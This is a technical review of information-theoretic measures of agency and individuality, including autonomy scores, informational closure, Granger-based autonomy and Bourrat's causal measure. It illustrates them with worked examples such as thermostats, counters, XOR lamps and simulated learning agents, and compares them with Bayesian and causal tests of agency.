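# Information-theoretic tests of agency: autonomy, individuality and empowerment compared with Bayesian and causal tests

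## What an agency test is and the information measures it needs

An information-theoretic test of agency estimates how far a physical system behaves as an agent, with the mathematics that engineers use to rate communication lines. Most give their result in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Since the mid-2000s, researchers in artificial life, theoretical biology and artificial intelligence have proposed several such tests and tried them on patterns in simulated grid worlds, small evolved neural networks and simple controllers.

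The field has no agreed formal definition of an agent. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) draws on literature that describes agents as entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. It proposes formal definitions of entity, action and perception, but not of goals. The formulas for the information measures don't include goals either.

The measures fall into four families. Autonomy measures quantify how far a system determines its own next state. Individuality measures quantify how much information a system carries from its past into its future. Empowerment quantifies how much a system could change what it later senses. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, defines it as the capacity of an agent's actuation channel. Information flow measures quantify influence in both directions across the boundary between a system and its surroundings.

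A rival Bayesian test compares how well a goal-based and a rule-based description predict a system's behaviour. The rival causal test in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) counts a system as an agent if a change in how its actions affect the world would lead it to change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions.

### What goes in and what comes out

Every test needs a division of the world into a system and its environment. S and E denote their present states, and S' and E' their next states. A test also needs either a record of how these states followed one another or a model that gives the probability of each next state. *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares many candidate measures on small evolved networks, using both a table of each network's transition probabilities and a record of its activity during a navigation task.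 Scores from the activity record vary with the task, so Albantakis does not treat them as intrinsic properties of the network.

The observer chooses the boundary between system and environment, and the score can change with that choice. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, treat the boundary as part of the experimental set-up. They ran a ring of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, designated one stretch as the system, and measured whether influence ran mainly out of that stretch or into it. On a scale from −1 (inward) to 1 (outward), the balance was −0.438 when the stretch was six cells wide and +0.115 when it was twenty. Widening the stretch also changed the rule that the added cells followed, so the boundary alone may not explain the reversal. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues based a measure of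 autonomy on the division between system and environment, but ended by questioning that division.

The time step also matters. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) warn in *The information theory of individuality* that an observer is unlikely to see the regularities the scores depend on if the intervals are very short or very long.

The information measures yield a score, the Bayesian test yields a probability, and the causal test yields a yes or no. Deciding from a score whether something is an agent requires a threshold. The review *Hybrid Life* (2022) describes one of the autonomy measures as "the more self-predictability, the more agency", but gives no threshold. Suppose someone tosses ten coins once and leaves them on a table. Their faces now perfectly predict their faces a minute later, and over many such tables that prediction scores ten bits. A thermostat with a single on-off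 contact can score at most one bit, so any threshold low enough to count the thermostat as an agent would also count the coins.

Krakauer and colleagues accept that individuality comes in degrees. They show that their two main scores never fall when an observer counts more of the environment as part of the system, so a search for the highest score would tend to include the surroundings too. They write that finding a precise boundary would require a penalty on system size.

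Even a well-chosen threshold would miss some differences that matter. LuValle and colleagues simulated two controllers that had to reproduce a random binary signal through a noisy sensor, a noisy memory and a noisy actuator. One controller passed on its reading and the other inverted it. Every information score was the same for both, but the first succeeded in 78.8 percent of trials and the second in 21.2 percent.

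### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The measures all build on quantities from information theory, which Shannon (1948) worked out for telegraphs and telephones in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon's example of a device that can store one bit was one with two stable positions, such as a relay. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) explains that an observer gains one bit each time a new fact rules out half of the remaining probability.

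Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable X before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over all the values x that X can take, and p(x) is the probability of x. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because guessing heads is usually right. A two-headed coin has an entropy of 0 bits.

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where the conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result. If the friend is always truthful, the mutual information between the call and the coin is 1 bit. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, at random, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.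 If the call doesn't depend on the coin, the mutual information is zero. Mutual information is symmetric, meaning I(X;Y) = I(Y;X), so it alone cannot show which of two variables influences the other.

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the mutual information between X and Y for an observer who already knows Z. It can be larger or smaller than I(X;Y). Suppose a lamp lights only when two fair coins differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). One coin alone gives 0 bits about the lamp, because the lamp is equally likely to be on or off whichever face shows. For an observer who has seen the other coin, the same coin gives 1 bit. LuValle and colleagues use this arrangement to show that a joint experiment on two sources can reveal influence that neither source shows alone. Conditioning can also remove information. If two friends truthfully report the same fair coin toss, their reports share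 1 bit, but for an observer who saw the toss, one report adds nothing about the other.

A channel turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities, like the friend who errs one time in ten. The amount of information that passes through depends on the input as well as the channel. Through the friend, a two-headed coin sends 0 bits per toss, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten sends about 0.21, and a fair coin sends 0.53. A channel's capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output over all ways of choosing the input. No other coin does better than the fair one, so the friend's capacity is 0.53 bits per toss. Shannon made the same distinction between capacity and actual use with a teletype, a machine that sends typed characters by wire. With 32 symbols, each worth five bits, a line that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits a second, whether or not the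 source that feeds it ever reaches that rate. Empowerment is a channel capacity, so a system can have a high score while hardly using its influence.

### The loop between system and environment

Krakauer and colleagues model the interaction of system and environment as a pair of channels. Both take the present system state S and environment state E. One gives the probability of each next system state S', and the other gives the probability of each next environment state E'. In a diagram of this model, an arrow runs from each of S and E to each of S' and E', and the pattern repeats at every step. There is no arrow between S' and E' because neither affects the other within a step. No arrow skips a step, so older states don't improve predictions made from S and E.

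A household thermostat fits the drawing. Let S be its contact, open or closed, and E the room temperature. The contact closes when the temperature falls below 19 degrees, which starts the heater, and opens above 21. Between those temperatures it stays as it was, so S' depends on S as well as on E. E', the temperature a few minutes later, depends on both E and S.

### Observed distributions and two kinds of intervention

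The results of these formulas depend on where their probabilities come from. The observed distribution gives the frequency of each state while the system runs undisturbed. Suppose a log kept all winter records whether the thermostat's contact is open or closed and whether the room is comfortable or cold. If the thermostat works well, the room is comfortable in every entry. The room's recorded state then has zero entropy, so it shares no information with any variable, even the contact that keeps the room warm.

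A state intervention, in which the experimenter sets a variable to a value for one step and leaves the rules alone, exposes the connection. For example, on cold nights a fair coin could decide each hour whether the contact stays closed or the experimenter holds it open. If the room turns cold in exactly the hours when the contact is open, the coin and the room share one full bit of information. LuValle and colleagues do the same with their cells, using a fair coin to decide whether one cell flips. The method works, Albantakis explains, because a system left to itself may never pass through all its possible states, but an experimenter can put it into each of them.

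Observation can also overstate causal influence. Thermostats in two neighbouring flats both close their contacts on cold nights, so their logs share information, but forcing one contact open does not affect the other. Feedback causes a similar overestimate. When a sequence of inputs and a sequence of outputs affect each other, according to a derivation in *Directed Information* (2026), the average gap between observing the inputs and imposing them equals the information that flows back from past outputs into the inputs. In 2008 Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined "information flow" as the mutual information between a source and a target when the experimenter sets the source at random and holds chosen background variables fixed. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives the formula.

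A mechanism intervention changes a rule. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater is rewired to cool the room. The existing thermostat still closes its contact when the room is cold, which makes the room colder and keeps the contact closed. Because it does not adapt, it is not an agent on their account. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

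The two interventions also differ in whether the system can adapt to them. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse that looks for cheese on slippery ice over many rounds. Changing the ice or the cheese's usual place for all the rounds is a mechanism intervention, and the mouse can adjust to it. Moving the mouse in one late round, after its habits have settled, is a state intervention, which the mouse cannot adjust to. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) formally define both kinds in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*. They also drop the assumption in earlier work that either every agent or none learns of an intervention before choosing a policy.

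### The chain rule

The autonomy and individuality scores turn on a single identity. The present states of system and environment together give some amount of information about the system's next state, I(S';S,E), and the chain rule splits that amount in two ways:

I(S';S,E) = I(S';S) + I(S';E|S)

I(S';S,E) = I(S';E) + I(S';S|E)

The proof starts from the total, I(S';S,E) = H(S') − H(S'|S,E). Subtracting and adding H(S'|S) splits this into H(S') − H(S'|S), which is I(S';S), and H(S'|S) − H(S'|S,E), which is I(S';E|S). Using H(S'|E) instead gives the other split, I(S';E) + I(S';S|E).

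The split I(S';S) + I(S';E|S) attributes to the system everything that its own state predicts, and to the environment only what it adds. The split I(S';E) + I(S';S|E) takes out the environment's share first. Suppose S and E are independent fair coins and S' follows the lamp's XOR rule, so the total is 1 bit. Neither S nor E predicts S' alone, so I(S';S) and I(S';E) are both 0, while I(S';E|S) and I(S';S|E) are both 1. The first split therefore attributes the whole bit to the environment, and the second attributes it to the system. If S and E instead always show the same face and S' repeats it, the total is again 1 bit, but I(S';S) is 1 and I(S';S|E) is 0, so the first split attributes the bit to the system and the second to the environment.

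Each way of giving credit has its own score. Self-prediction, A*, is I(S';S), and autonomy given the environment, A, is I(S';S|E). The transfer entropy into the system is I(S';E|S), and the system is informationally closed when this is zero.

The chain rule holds for any single joint distribution of S, E and S', whether it comes from logged data or from an experiment that sets S and E together. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that the rule need not hold for Ay and Polani's information flow. Each term of the flow can come from a different experiment that sets different variables, so the terms need not add up to a common total.

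## Autonomy: how far a system determines its own next state

The scores A* and A come from *Autonomy* (2008), by Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues. They called their proposal tentative and were surprised that so few people had tried to measure autonomy, a basic concept in artificial life. The proposal built on a 2006 working paper by Ay and colleagues, the same four researchers.

On their account an autonomous system meets two conditions. Its environment does not fix its next state, and its own present state does. A leaf in the wind fails because the wind fixes where it goes. A tossed coin fails because nothing fixes how it lands. The measure puts both conditions into one subtraction:

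A_m = H(S'|E, E₋₁, …, E₋ₘ) − H(S'|S, E, E₋₁, …, E₋ₘ)

E₋₁ is the environment's state one step before the present, and m is the number of earlier steps that the observer takes into account. H(S'|E, …) is the uncertainty about the system's next state for an observer who has watched only the environment, and it is high when the environment does not determine that state. H(S'|S, E, …) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer also sees the system's present state, and it is low when the present state determines the next one. The difference is the conditional mutual information I(S';S|E, …), which is the score A when m = 0. Albantakis numbers these scores from one, so A₀ here is A₁ there.

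A fair coin tossed at every step scores 0 bits. An observer who watches only the environment has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next face, and seeing the current face doesn't reduce it, so the score is 1 − 1. A lamp that is always on also scores 0, but as 0 − 0, because there was no uncertainty to remove. A counter that cycles through 0, 1, 2 and 3 scores 2 − 0 = 2 bits, because an observer who doesn't know its current value faces four equally likely next values, and seeing the current value removes all the uncertainty. If the counter repeats its current value one time in ten instead of advancing, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after seeing that value, and the score drops to 1.53 bits.

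The counter's 2 bits depend on the observer not knowing its position beforehand. Someone who started the counter at 0 and has kept count since has no uncertainty about its position, so the formula gives 0. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, avoid this by using the fraction of time a system spends in each state over a long run, which is a quarter for each value of the counter. They warn that these fractions are harder to interpret for systems that run in a cycle.

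### When to use A and when to use A*

The measure A suits a system that is driven by its environment but cannot affect it. Suppose the wind blows from the north or the south and keeps its direction from one step to the next nine times in ten. A weathervane's next position is always the wind's present direction. The vane's present position predicts its next one fairly well, so A* is 0.53 bits, but only because the wind tends to keep its direction. Once the wind's direction, E, is known, the vane's present position adds nothing to the prediction, so A is 0. Because the vane cannot affect the wind, none of what the wind predicts is due to the vane, and A can safely exclude it.

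For a system that controls its environment, A is too low. Suppose the four-state counter rings a bell one step after each 0, and the bell is the environment. The counter runs as independently as before, and A* is still 2 bits. But knowing whether the bell is ringing leaves only 1.19 bits of uncertainty about the counter's state, knowing the bell's last two states leaves 0.5, and knowing its last three leaves none. So A₀ is 1.19, A₁ is 0.5 and A₂ is 0. Bertschinger and colleagues therefore ignore the environment's history and use A* when a system has full control over its environment.

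Most systems affect their environment and are affected by it, so observation may not show which of the two determines the system's next state. For example, suppose the system and the environment are two wheels with four positions each, and one wheel turns by itself while the other follows it a step behind. All the information scores are the same whichever wheel leads (A* is 2 bits and A is 0), because the formulas don't depend on how the positions are labelled.

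If the observer knows how the parts interact, the 2008 proposal offers a causal version of each score, based on intervening on the system's state. Albantakis explains that to find the causal A*, an experimenter sets S at random, giving each state its usual probability, and measures how much information the imposed state gives about the next one. Suppose the experimenter spins the system's wheel to a random position. If this wheel leads, the imposed position determines its next one, and the causal A* is 2 bits. If it follows the other wheel, that wheel determines its next position, and the causal A* is 0.

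The result depends on how often the experimenter sets each state. To calculate a related measure, effective information, the experimenter sets every possible state equally often. For a latch that stays wherever someone puts it but has always been off, the causal A* is 0 bits because it uses only the "off" position, while effective information is 1 bit because it uses both positions.

The causal version does not solve the problem of synergy, where system and environment determine the next state only in combination. In the XOR example, setting S by another coin toss leaves both A and A* unchanged. Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that in such cases the next state cannot be attributed to the system or the environment alone.

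Ingel and colleagues try to separate the contributions with a technique called partial information decomposition. It divides the total information I(S';S,E) into four parts. Two of them are unique information, which only the system's state or only the environment's state provides. Shared information is available from either one, and synergistic information only from both together. In these terms:

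A = unique information of the system + synergistic information

A* = unique information of the system + shared information

They suspect that the system's unique information captures autonomy better than A does, but they leave the question open. Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the four parts, although the two methods that Ingel and colleagues tried gave similar results. The decomposition also starts from the observed distribution, so it cannot show which of the two wheels leads, as all 2 bits are shared information in either case.

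Ingel and colleagues applied the decomposition to a simulated agent that learned to collect food in the corners of a five-by-five grid. The agent's state was the corner or corners it was heading towards. By the end of training, shared information had risen and both A and A* had fallen. When uncollected food had only a 4 percent chance of disappearing at each step, the best policy was always to go after it, and the fully trained agent's unique information was 0. The food's location alone predicted where the agent would head next. Ingel and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because poor policies leave more freedom than optimal ones, in which case a low autonomy score can indicate skill.

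### Informational closure

Informational closure, a transfer entropy of zero into the system, can be trivial or non-trivial. The counter without a bell is closed for a trivial reason, since its environment has no connection with it. Closure is non-trivial when the environment does carry information about the system's next state, but the system's own state already contains all of it. The measure of non-trivial informational closure follows from the two ways of splitting the total information:

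A* − A = I(S';E) − I(S';E|S)

The measure is large when the environment predicts the system's next state well but adds little to what the system's own current state predicts. It is 2 bits for each of the two wheels.

A closed system can still depend on its environment. The leading wheel determines every move of the following wheel, but each move is predictable from the following wheel's own position. In *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* (2020), Chang, Biehl and colleagues distinguish between a system that models its environment and one that merely copies its input. Both can reach non-trivial closure. The difference matters a good deal to them because they propose that every process with a positive score for non-trivial closure is conscious. They argue that a model can score higher than a copy when the environment is more predictable than the signals the system receives from it.

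The difference A* − A can be high even when a system is far from closed. Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, studied a system that learns the odds of a random event by Bayesian updating, which it does only by keeping a tally of the outcomes. They found that its score against the whole past sequence of outcomes equals the entropy of the tally minus the entropy of a single outcome. With a fair coin, the score is 0.5 bits after two tosses, 1.7 after ten and 3.4 after a hundred, and it grows without limit. But each new toss still brings 1 bit that the tally could not predict, so the system never becomes closed.

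Biehl and Kanai treat this as a sanity check. The tally comes to represent the odds correctly, so any measure of modelling should rise, and this one does. They hoped that a single-step version of the score would show how much the system learned from each outcome, but the amount learned also depends on what the system believed at the start, which the score leaves out.

The score can be negative, and in the XOR case it is −1. Ingel and colleagues and Albantakis both read a negative value as a sign of synergy. Krakauer and colleagues use the same formula but expect a high value when system and environment are in a synergistic relationship. That expectation is inconsistent with the XOR case and with the decomposition, in which A* − A equals shared information minus synergistic information.

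Later papers use closure in other ways. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) applies it to levels of description, and calls a coarse description emergent if adding finer details doesn't improve predictions of its future from its present. Whether the four-state counter shows an odd or an even number is such a description, because odd and even alternate and knowing the exact number doesn't improve the prediction. *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations* (2026) proposes finding a system's boundary without information measures, by looking for closed loops of causal and constitutive relations. Outside causes can still affect a system with such a boundary.

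### Measuring autonomy by regression

Estimating A_m from data takes many observations because the number of possible histories multiplies with each added step. An environment with ten states has 100,000 possible histories of five steps. *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (Seth, 2010) proposed a measure that is easier to apply. In Granger causality, one series of measurements counts as a cause of another if its past improves forecasts of the other. Seth's measure, G-autonomy, is how much a variable's own past improves a forecast that already uses the past of its environment.

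Calculating G-autonomy takes two regressions. One predicts the variable from the environment's past alone, and the other adds the variable's own past. G-autonomy is the logarithm of the ratio of their error variances, so it is zero if the variable's own past doesn't improve the prediction.

Barnett, Barrett and Seth connected the regression approach to information theory in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*. Swapping the system and the environment in their algebra turns G-autonomy into a form of A_m. For Gaussian variables, which follow a joint bell curve, the information that the system's own past adds is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without that past to the error variance with it. If the system's past cuts the error variance from 4 to 1, it adds 1 bit. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) argued for a reformulated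 G-autonomy in work on Granger causality between groups of variables.

In Seth's simulation of predation, G-autonomy increased as the agents adapted through evolution. But in the grid world of Ingel and colleagues, autonomy scores had fallen by the time the agent reached its best policy. Although the two studies used different measures and tasks, their results suggest that adaptation does not consistently raise or lower autonomy.

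Linear regression also misses regularities that A_m detects. A regression on the last value of the four-state counter explains only 4 percent of the variance, which corresponds to 0.03 bits instead of 2. A regression on the last three values predicts the counter perfectly, because any four successive values sum to 6. The error variance is therefore zero, which makes the score infinite.

### Does memory count as autonomy?

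The choice of m determines how much of a system's memory counts as autonomy. For example, a system might take on the colour of each flash it sees and keep that colour until the next one. At each step there is an even chance of a flash, which is equally likely to be red or green. In the half of steps without a flash, the system's next colour comes entirely from its memory, so A₀ is 0.5 bits. Including each additional step of flash history halves the score, to 0.25 bits for A₁ and 0.03 for A₄, because a record that goes back to the last flash is enough to work out the system's colour.

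Suppose the memory is faulty and the colour flips at random in one step out of ten. However long the record of flashes, the observer still learns something by looking at the system, because the record doesn't show which flips have occurred. With a very long history, the score settles at about 0.15 bits, so the faulty memory counts as more autonomous than the reliable one, which ends up with a score of zero. Albantakis raises the general problem that, for a large enough m, the score may reflect only the random noise within a system.

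The problem affects only systems that get their states from the environment. The counter without a bell keeps its 2 bits for any m, since nothing in the environment set its position. But most of what organisms and learning machines store comes from outside. Albantakis found about 1 bit of autonomy in evolved networks whose task required them to remember what a symbol meant, and suspects that a longer history would have reduced it to zero.

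Albantakis replies that memory frees a system from its immediate circumstances, so it shouldn't be discounted altogether, although leaving it out may make sense for some purposes. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report also called *Autonomy*, likewise found a close relationship between autonomy and memory in simple systems.

Ingel and colleagues tested the connection by varying how much an agent relied on its memory. The agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, and in some rounds the pattern was invisible. They trained agents at 11 probabilities of an invisible round, from 0 to 1, with 30 random starts for each, and measured A₀ with the agent's memory as its state. A₀ made up a small part of the total information about the agent's next state when up to half the rounds were invisible, and most of it when more than half were.

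They then corrupted a fifth of the visible symbols. In the conditions where the pattern was usually invisible, agents with more unique information in their memory tended to cope better with the errors. This is some evidence that the memory A₀ measures helps agents resist outside interference, which is part of what people ordinarily mean by autonomy. A score with a long history would leave out much of this memory. Either choice of m is valid, but scores with different values of m measure different things and should not be compared.

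### Larger clocks score higher

A counter with n equally likely states scores log₂ n bits. An hour hand that jumps between twelve positions scores 3.6 bits, and a twelve-hour digital clock that shows seconds has 43,200 readings and scores 15.4 bits. It is unclear in what sense the digital clock is about four times as autonomous.

To adjust for size, Ingel and colleagues divide each score by the total information I(S';S,E), so a perfect clock scores 1 however many states it has. In their experiment, the raw A₀ fell as invisible rounds became more common, because the total fell, but A₀'s share of the total rose.

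However, the adjustment removes too much, because any system that its environment doesn't affect scores 1 as long as its present state provides any information about its next one. The counter that slips one time in ten scores 1, and so does a coin that lands on its previous face 51 percent of the time, even though its present face provides only 0.0003 bits about the next. Dividing by the entropy of the next state would preserve the differences between these systems, giving 1 for the perfect counter, 0.77 for the slipping one and almost 0 for the coin.

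Krakauer and colleagues propose drawing a system's boundary by adding variables as long as autonomy rises and the transfer entropy into the system falls. This bears on the objection because a large score may come from lumping unrelated things together. Suppose the four-state counter displays its value as two binary digits. The right digit flips at every step, and the left digit flips only when the right one is 1. The left digit alone has an A* of 0 and receives 1 bit per step from the right digit. Adding the right digit raises A* to 2 bits and reduces the transfer entropy to 0, so the rule correctly joins them. Adding an unrelated clock would raise A* again, but the transfer entropy is already 0 and cannot fall further, so the rule excludes the clock.

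The result depends on where the search begins. The right digit alone is closed, so a search that starts there stops at once and never finds the left digit. Closure alone also cannot show that variables belong together because, as Albantakis points out, it may look much the same for several independent modules as for one unified system.

The rule also assumes that a system consists of the same variables throughout. Bertschinger and colleagues tried their measure on gliders, small patterns that move across the grid of a simulation called the Game of Life. A glider occupies different cells as it moves, so it can't be identified with a fixed set of cells. For this kind of reason, Biehl argues that treating an agent as a fixed set of variables is too restrictive, and proposes to identify entities as patterns that extend over space and time.

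Even with the right boundary, a large clock keeps its large score. This objection has less force on Albantakis's account, which treats autonomy as having several aspects. Self-determination is how far a system determines its own internal states, closure is its independence from the environment, and agency is how far its internal mechanisms determine its actions. A* and A measure self-determination. The digital clock has a lot of self-determination and is also closed, but it has no actions to assess if its display affects nothing around it.

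## Individuality: information carried from past to future

Biologists disagree about what makes something a single living thing, and Krakauer and colleagues use the autonomy scores A* and A to answer this. The usual criteria include reproduction, a membrane, an immune system that separates self from non-self, and natural selection on the thing as a unit. Each criterion has difficult cases. In many ant species most workers never reproduce, and neither does the colony as a whole, yet the colony persists and adapts. A virus cannot copy itself without a host cell's machinery, but it evolves and remains distinct from its host.

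"The Information Theory of Individuality" proposes that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. A membrane may be just one way for a system to stay intact, so the paper seeks a general definition that does not depend on it. Ideally, visitors to an exoplanet could use the definition to pick out individuals without knowing what kind of life to expect. The paper compares the transfer of information to a telephone line, on which a parent sends its DNA to its offspring and mutation is the noise. The sender and receiver can also be the same organism at two times. The paper treats the transmission of close to the maximum amount of information as evidence of individuality.

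On this account, individuality can occur at any scale and to any degree. It can also be nested, so a cell, the body it belongs to and that body's population may all be individuals. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is an Individual?*, Krakauer extends the list to companies, cities and even theories.

A property can stay the same without carrying information from past to future. One person's blood group never varies, so it scores 0 in a record of that person's life. In a population split evenly between two blood groups, a person's group today gives 1 bit about their group tomorrow. The score therefore depends on whether the probabilities describe one individual over time or a whole population. Measuring inheritance requires population probabilities, because DNA carries information from parent to offspring only if families differ.

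### Organismal, colonial and environmentally determined individuals

Krakauer and colleagues interpret the scores with partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, and give each of its four parts a biological reading. The system's unique information is memory that it maintains itself. Shared information is what the system has in common with its environment through adaptation or learning. The environment's unique information is outside influence. Synergistic information, which they call complementary, matters when the right response depends on both internal state and outside conditions. A* is still the system's unique information plus the shared part, and A is its unique information plus the synergistic part. The other two terms of the chain rule divide in the same way:

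nC = unique information of the environment + synergistic information

I(S';E) = unique information of the environment + shared information

The score nC is the transfer entropy into the system. Since A* + nC and A + I(S';E) both equal the total, only three of these four quantities are independent, which is too few to determine the four parts. Suppose the system alone predicts 0.6 bits of its next state, the environment alone predicts 0.5, and the two together predict 1. The shared part could then be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 bits, so researchers can disagree about how to calculate the parts. Krakauer and colleagues do not need to choose a method, because an observer can calculate A*, A and nC directly.

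They call A* organismal individuality and expect it to be high for organisms that have adapted to their surroundings and keep much private information. Krakauer's examples in Quanta Magazine are humans, other mammals and birds. They call A colonial individuality. Their own example is microbes, which share little information with their environment and adapt to it by continual regulation. Krakauer adds ant colonies and spiderwebs, which the environment partly supports. They call nC environmentally determined individuality, and the example is a tornado, which falls apart when the temperature or moisture changes.

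The tornado category is hard to reconcile with the definition, since a lamp that copies coin tosses made in another room has an nC of 1 bit but carries no information forward. In a 2014 draft of the theory, Krakauer and colleagues themselves took a high nC as a sign that the observer had chosen the wrong unit and was looking at poorly integrated components. Bourrat (2024), in *Adding causality to the information-theoretic perspective on individuality*, rejects nC as a measure of individuality because it relates the system to its environment, whereas individuality concerns the system's relation to its own past. A low nC also doesn't distinguish systems that carry information forward from those that don't, since a perfect clock and a fair coin tossed at every step both have an nC of 0. Bourrat keeps nC as a measure of how sensitive a system is to its surroundings, which seems the right use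 for it.

### A model with two binary units

Krakauer and colleagues illustrate the scores with two units, S and E, that each take the value −1 or +1 and update at the same moment. Leaving out a bias term, the probability that the next system state is +1 is:

p(S' = +1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(αs + βe + γse)))

Here s and e are the present states of the system and the environment. The weight α ties the system's next state to s, β ties it to e, and γ ties it to their product, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ. Suppose the environment is a fair coin tossed afresh at every step, one weight is 2 and the others are 0. The system's next state then equals the quantity multiplied by the nonzero weight with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2 percent. This leaves 0.13 bits of uncertainty, so s and e together give 0.87 bits of information about the next state, whichever weight is 2.

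| (α, β, γ) | What the system does | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | keeps its own state | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0) | copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |
| (0, 0, 2) | goes to +1 if the two match, −1 if they differ | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

At (2, 0, 0) the system's present state predicts its next one and the environment makes no difference, so all the information is unique to the system. At (0, 2, 0) the system copies the environment, so all the information is unique to the environment. Because the environment is random, the system's present state doesn't help predict what it will copy next. If the environment were steady, the copying system would also score high on A*. At (0, 0, 2) the rule is a slightly noisy XOR, so neither unit alone predicts anything and all the information is synergistic.

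The last row shows that the three forms can overlap. A and nC both include the same 0.87 bits, so the same information can qualify a system as both a colonial individual and an environmentally determined one. Krakauer and colleagues found that at high γ the two scores become almost indistinguishable.

They also report that the organismal and colonial forms coincide when γ is 0. This holds at (2, 0, 0) but not in general. At (2, 2, 0), the system's own state and the environment have equal weight. When the two agree, the system almost always follows them, and when they disagree, its next state is equally likely to be either value. Here A* is 0.19 bits, while A and nC are both 0.31. An observer who can also see the environment knows whether the system's next state is predictable, and that information is synergistic even though the model has no product term.

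### Why a larger system never scores lower

Krakauer and colleagues want the division between system and environment to come out of the analysis, so they ask what happens when the system takes in part of its environment. Call that part D and the rest of the environment R. Before the change, A* is I(S';S). Afterwards the chain rule gives:

new A* = I(S',D';S,D) = A* + I(D';S|S') + I(S',D';D|S)

Mutual information, conditional or not, is never negative, so the new score is at least as high as the old one. The same steps work for A, which starts as I(S';S|D,R):

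new A = I(S',D';S,D|R) = A + I(S',D';D|R) + I(D';S|R,D,S')

Both added terms are again nonnegative. If the system includes everything, no environment remains, and A* and A both equal the predictability of the whole world.

The 2014 draft by Krakauer and colleagues gave the opposite intuition, that adding a second animal's limbs to the system is unlikely to improve predictions about the first animal. That is reasonable, but the enlarged system's score also covers predictions about the added limbs, which are quite predictable from their own past.

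The transfer entropy into the system can go either way:

new nC = nC − I(S';D|S) + I(D';R|D,S',S)

The subtracted term is influence that used to come from outside and is now internal. The added term is outside influence on D, which the system acquires along with D. The system becomes more closed if the first is larger. The draft contains a related check for an observer who has no record of the environment. Write S₋₁ for the system's previous state. Because nothing in the model skips a step:

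nC = I(S';S₋₁|S) + I(S';E|S₋₁,S)

If knowing the previous state improves a prediction of the next state that already uses the present one, then nC is above zero and something outside is affecting the system. For example, the left binary digit of the four-state counter goes 0, 0, 1, 1 and repeats, so its present and previous values together determine the next one, but its present value alone does not. An observer who sees only the left digit's history can conclude that the boundary leaves something out, in this case the right digit.

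Krakauer and colleagues leave open how to penalize system size. In *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025) do so by dividing A* by the number of variables. They study a simulated ecosystem called Tangled Nature, in which a string of ten binary genes identifies each of 1,024 possible species. How fast a species reproduces depends on which other species are present and how numerous they are, and a mutated offspring belongs to a different species. At low mutation rates, a small set of species coexists for long stretches until a mutant disrupts it.

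Rajpal and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations at each mutation rate and measured how well the populations of a group of species predicted that group's populations a generation later. At mutation rates below 0.04, groups of three to nine species scored higher per species than single species. At rates of 0.042 and 0.045, single species scored highest, and above 0.05 no stable populations formed. When they made all interactions equally strong, no group larger than a pair showed an advantage, which suggests the result comes from the pattern of interactions, not from how they calculated the score.

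Dividing the score by group size removes the increase that comes only from adding species. If species are unrelated and equally predictable, the score per species is the same for any group size, so a rise means the species help to predict one another. The method is less reliable when some variables are more predictable than others. The left digit alone scores 0 bits. Joining it to an unrelated hour hand, which scores 3.6, gives 1.8 per variable, so the merger counts as an improvement on the digit alone. Rajpal and colleagues compare average scores by group size, which shows at what scale groups hold together but does not locate the boundary of any particular group.

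Searching for an individual's boundary also takes a lot of computation. Bourrat counts 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment, which is more than a billion for thirty variables. When the theory came out in 2020, its developers told Quanta Magazine that useful algorithms were still a long way off.

### Bourrat's causal measure

Bourrat accepts the definition of an individual but objects that A* and A measure association, not causation. If an individual carries information forward, its earlier states should help cause its later ones. A* can be high even when they don't, as with the weathervane, which only follows the wind. Bourrat regards such a thing as reconstructed at every step, and so not an individual.

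The replacement is:

Â = I(S';Ŝ)

The hat on S means that an experimenter sets the system's state. Turning the vane by hand has no effect on where the wind puts it next, so its Â is 0. Bourrat lets the experimenter use equal frequencies, the frequencies observed in the population, or those in a normal range, depending on the purpose. With observed frequencies, Â is the causal A* that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2008. Bourrat notes the similarity and is surprised that the 2020 theory did not build on the 2008 work, which had several of the same developers.

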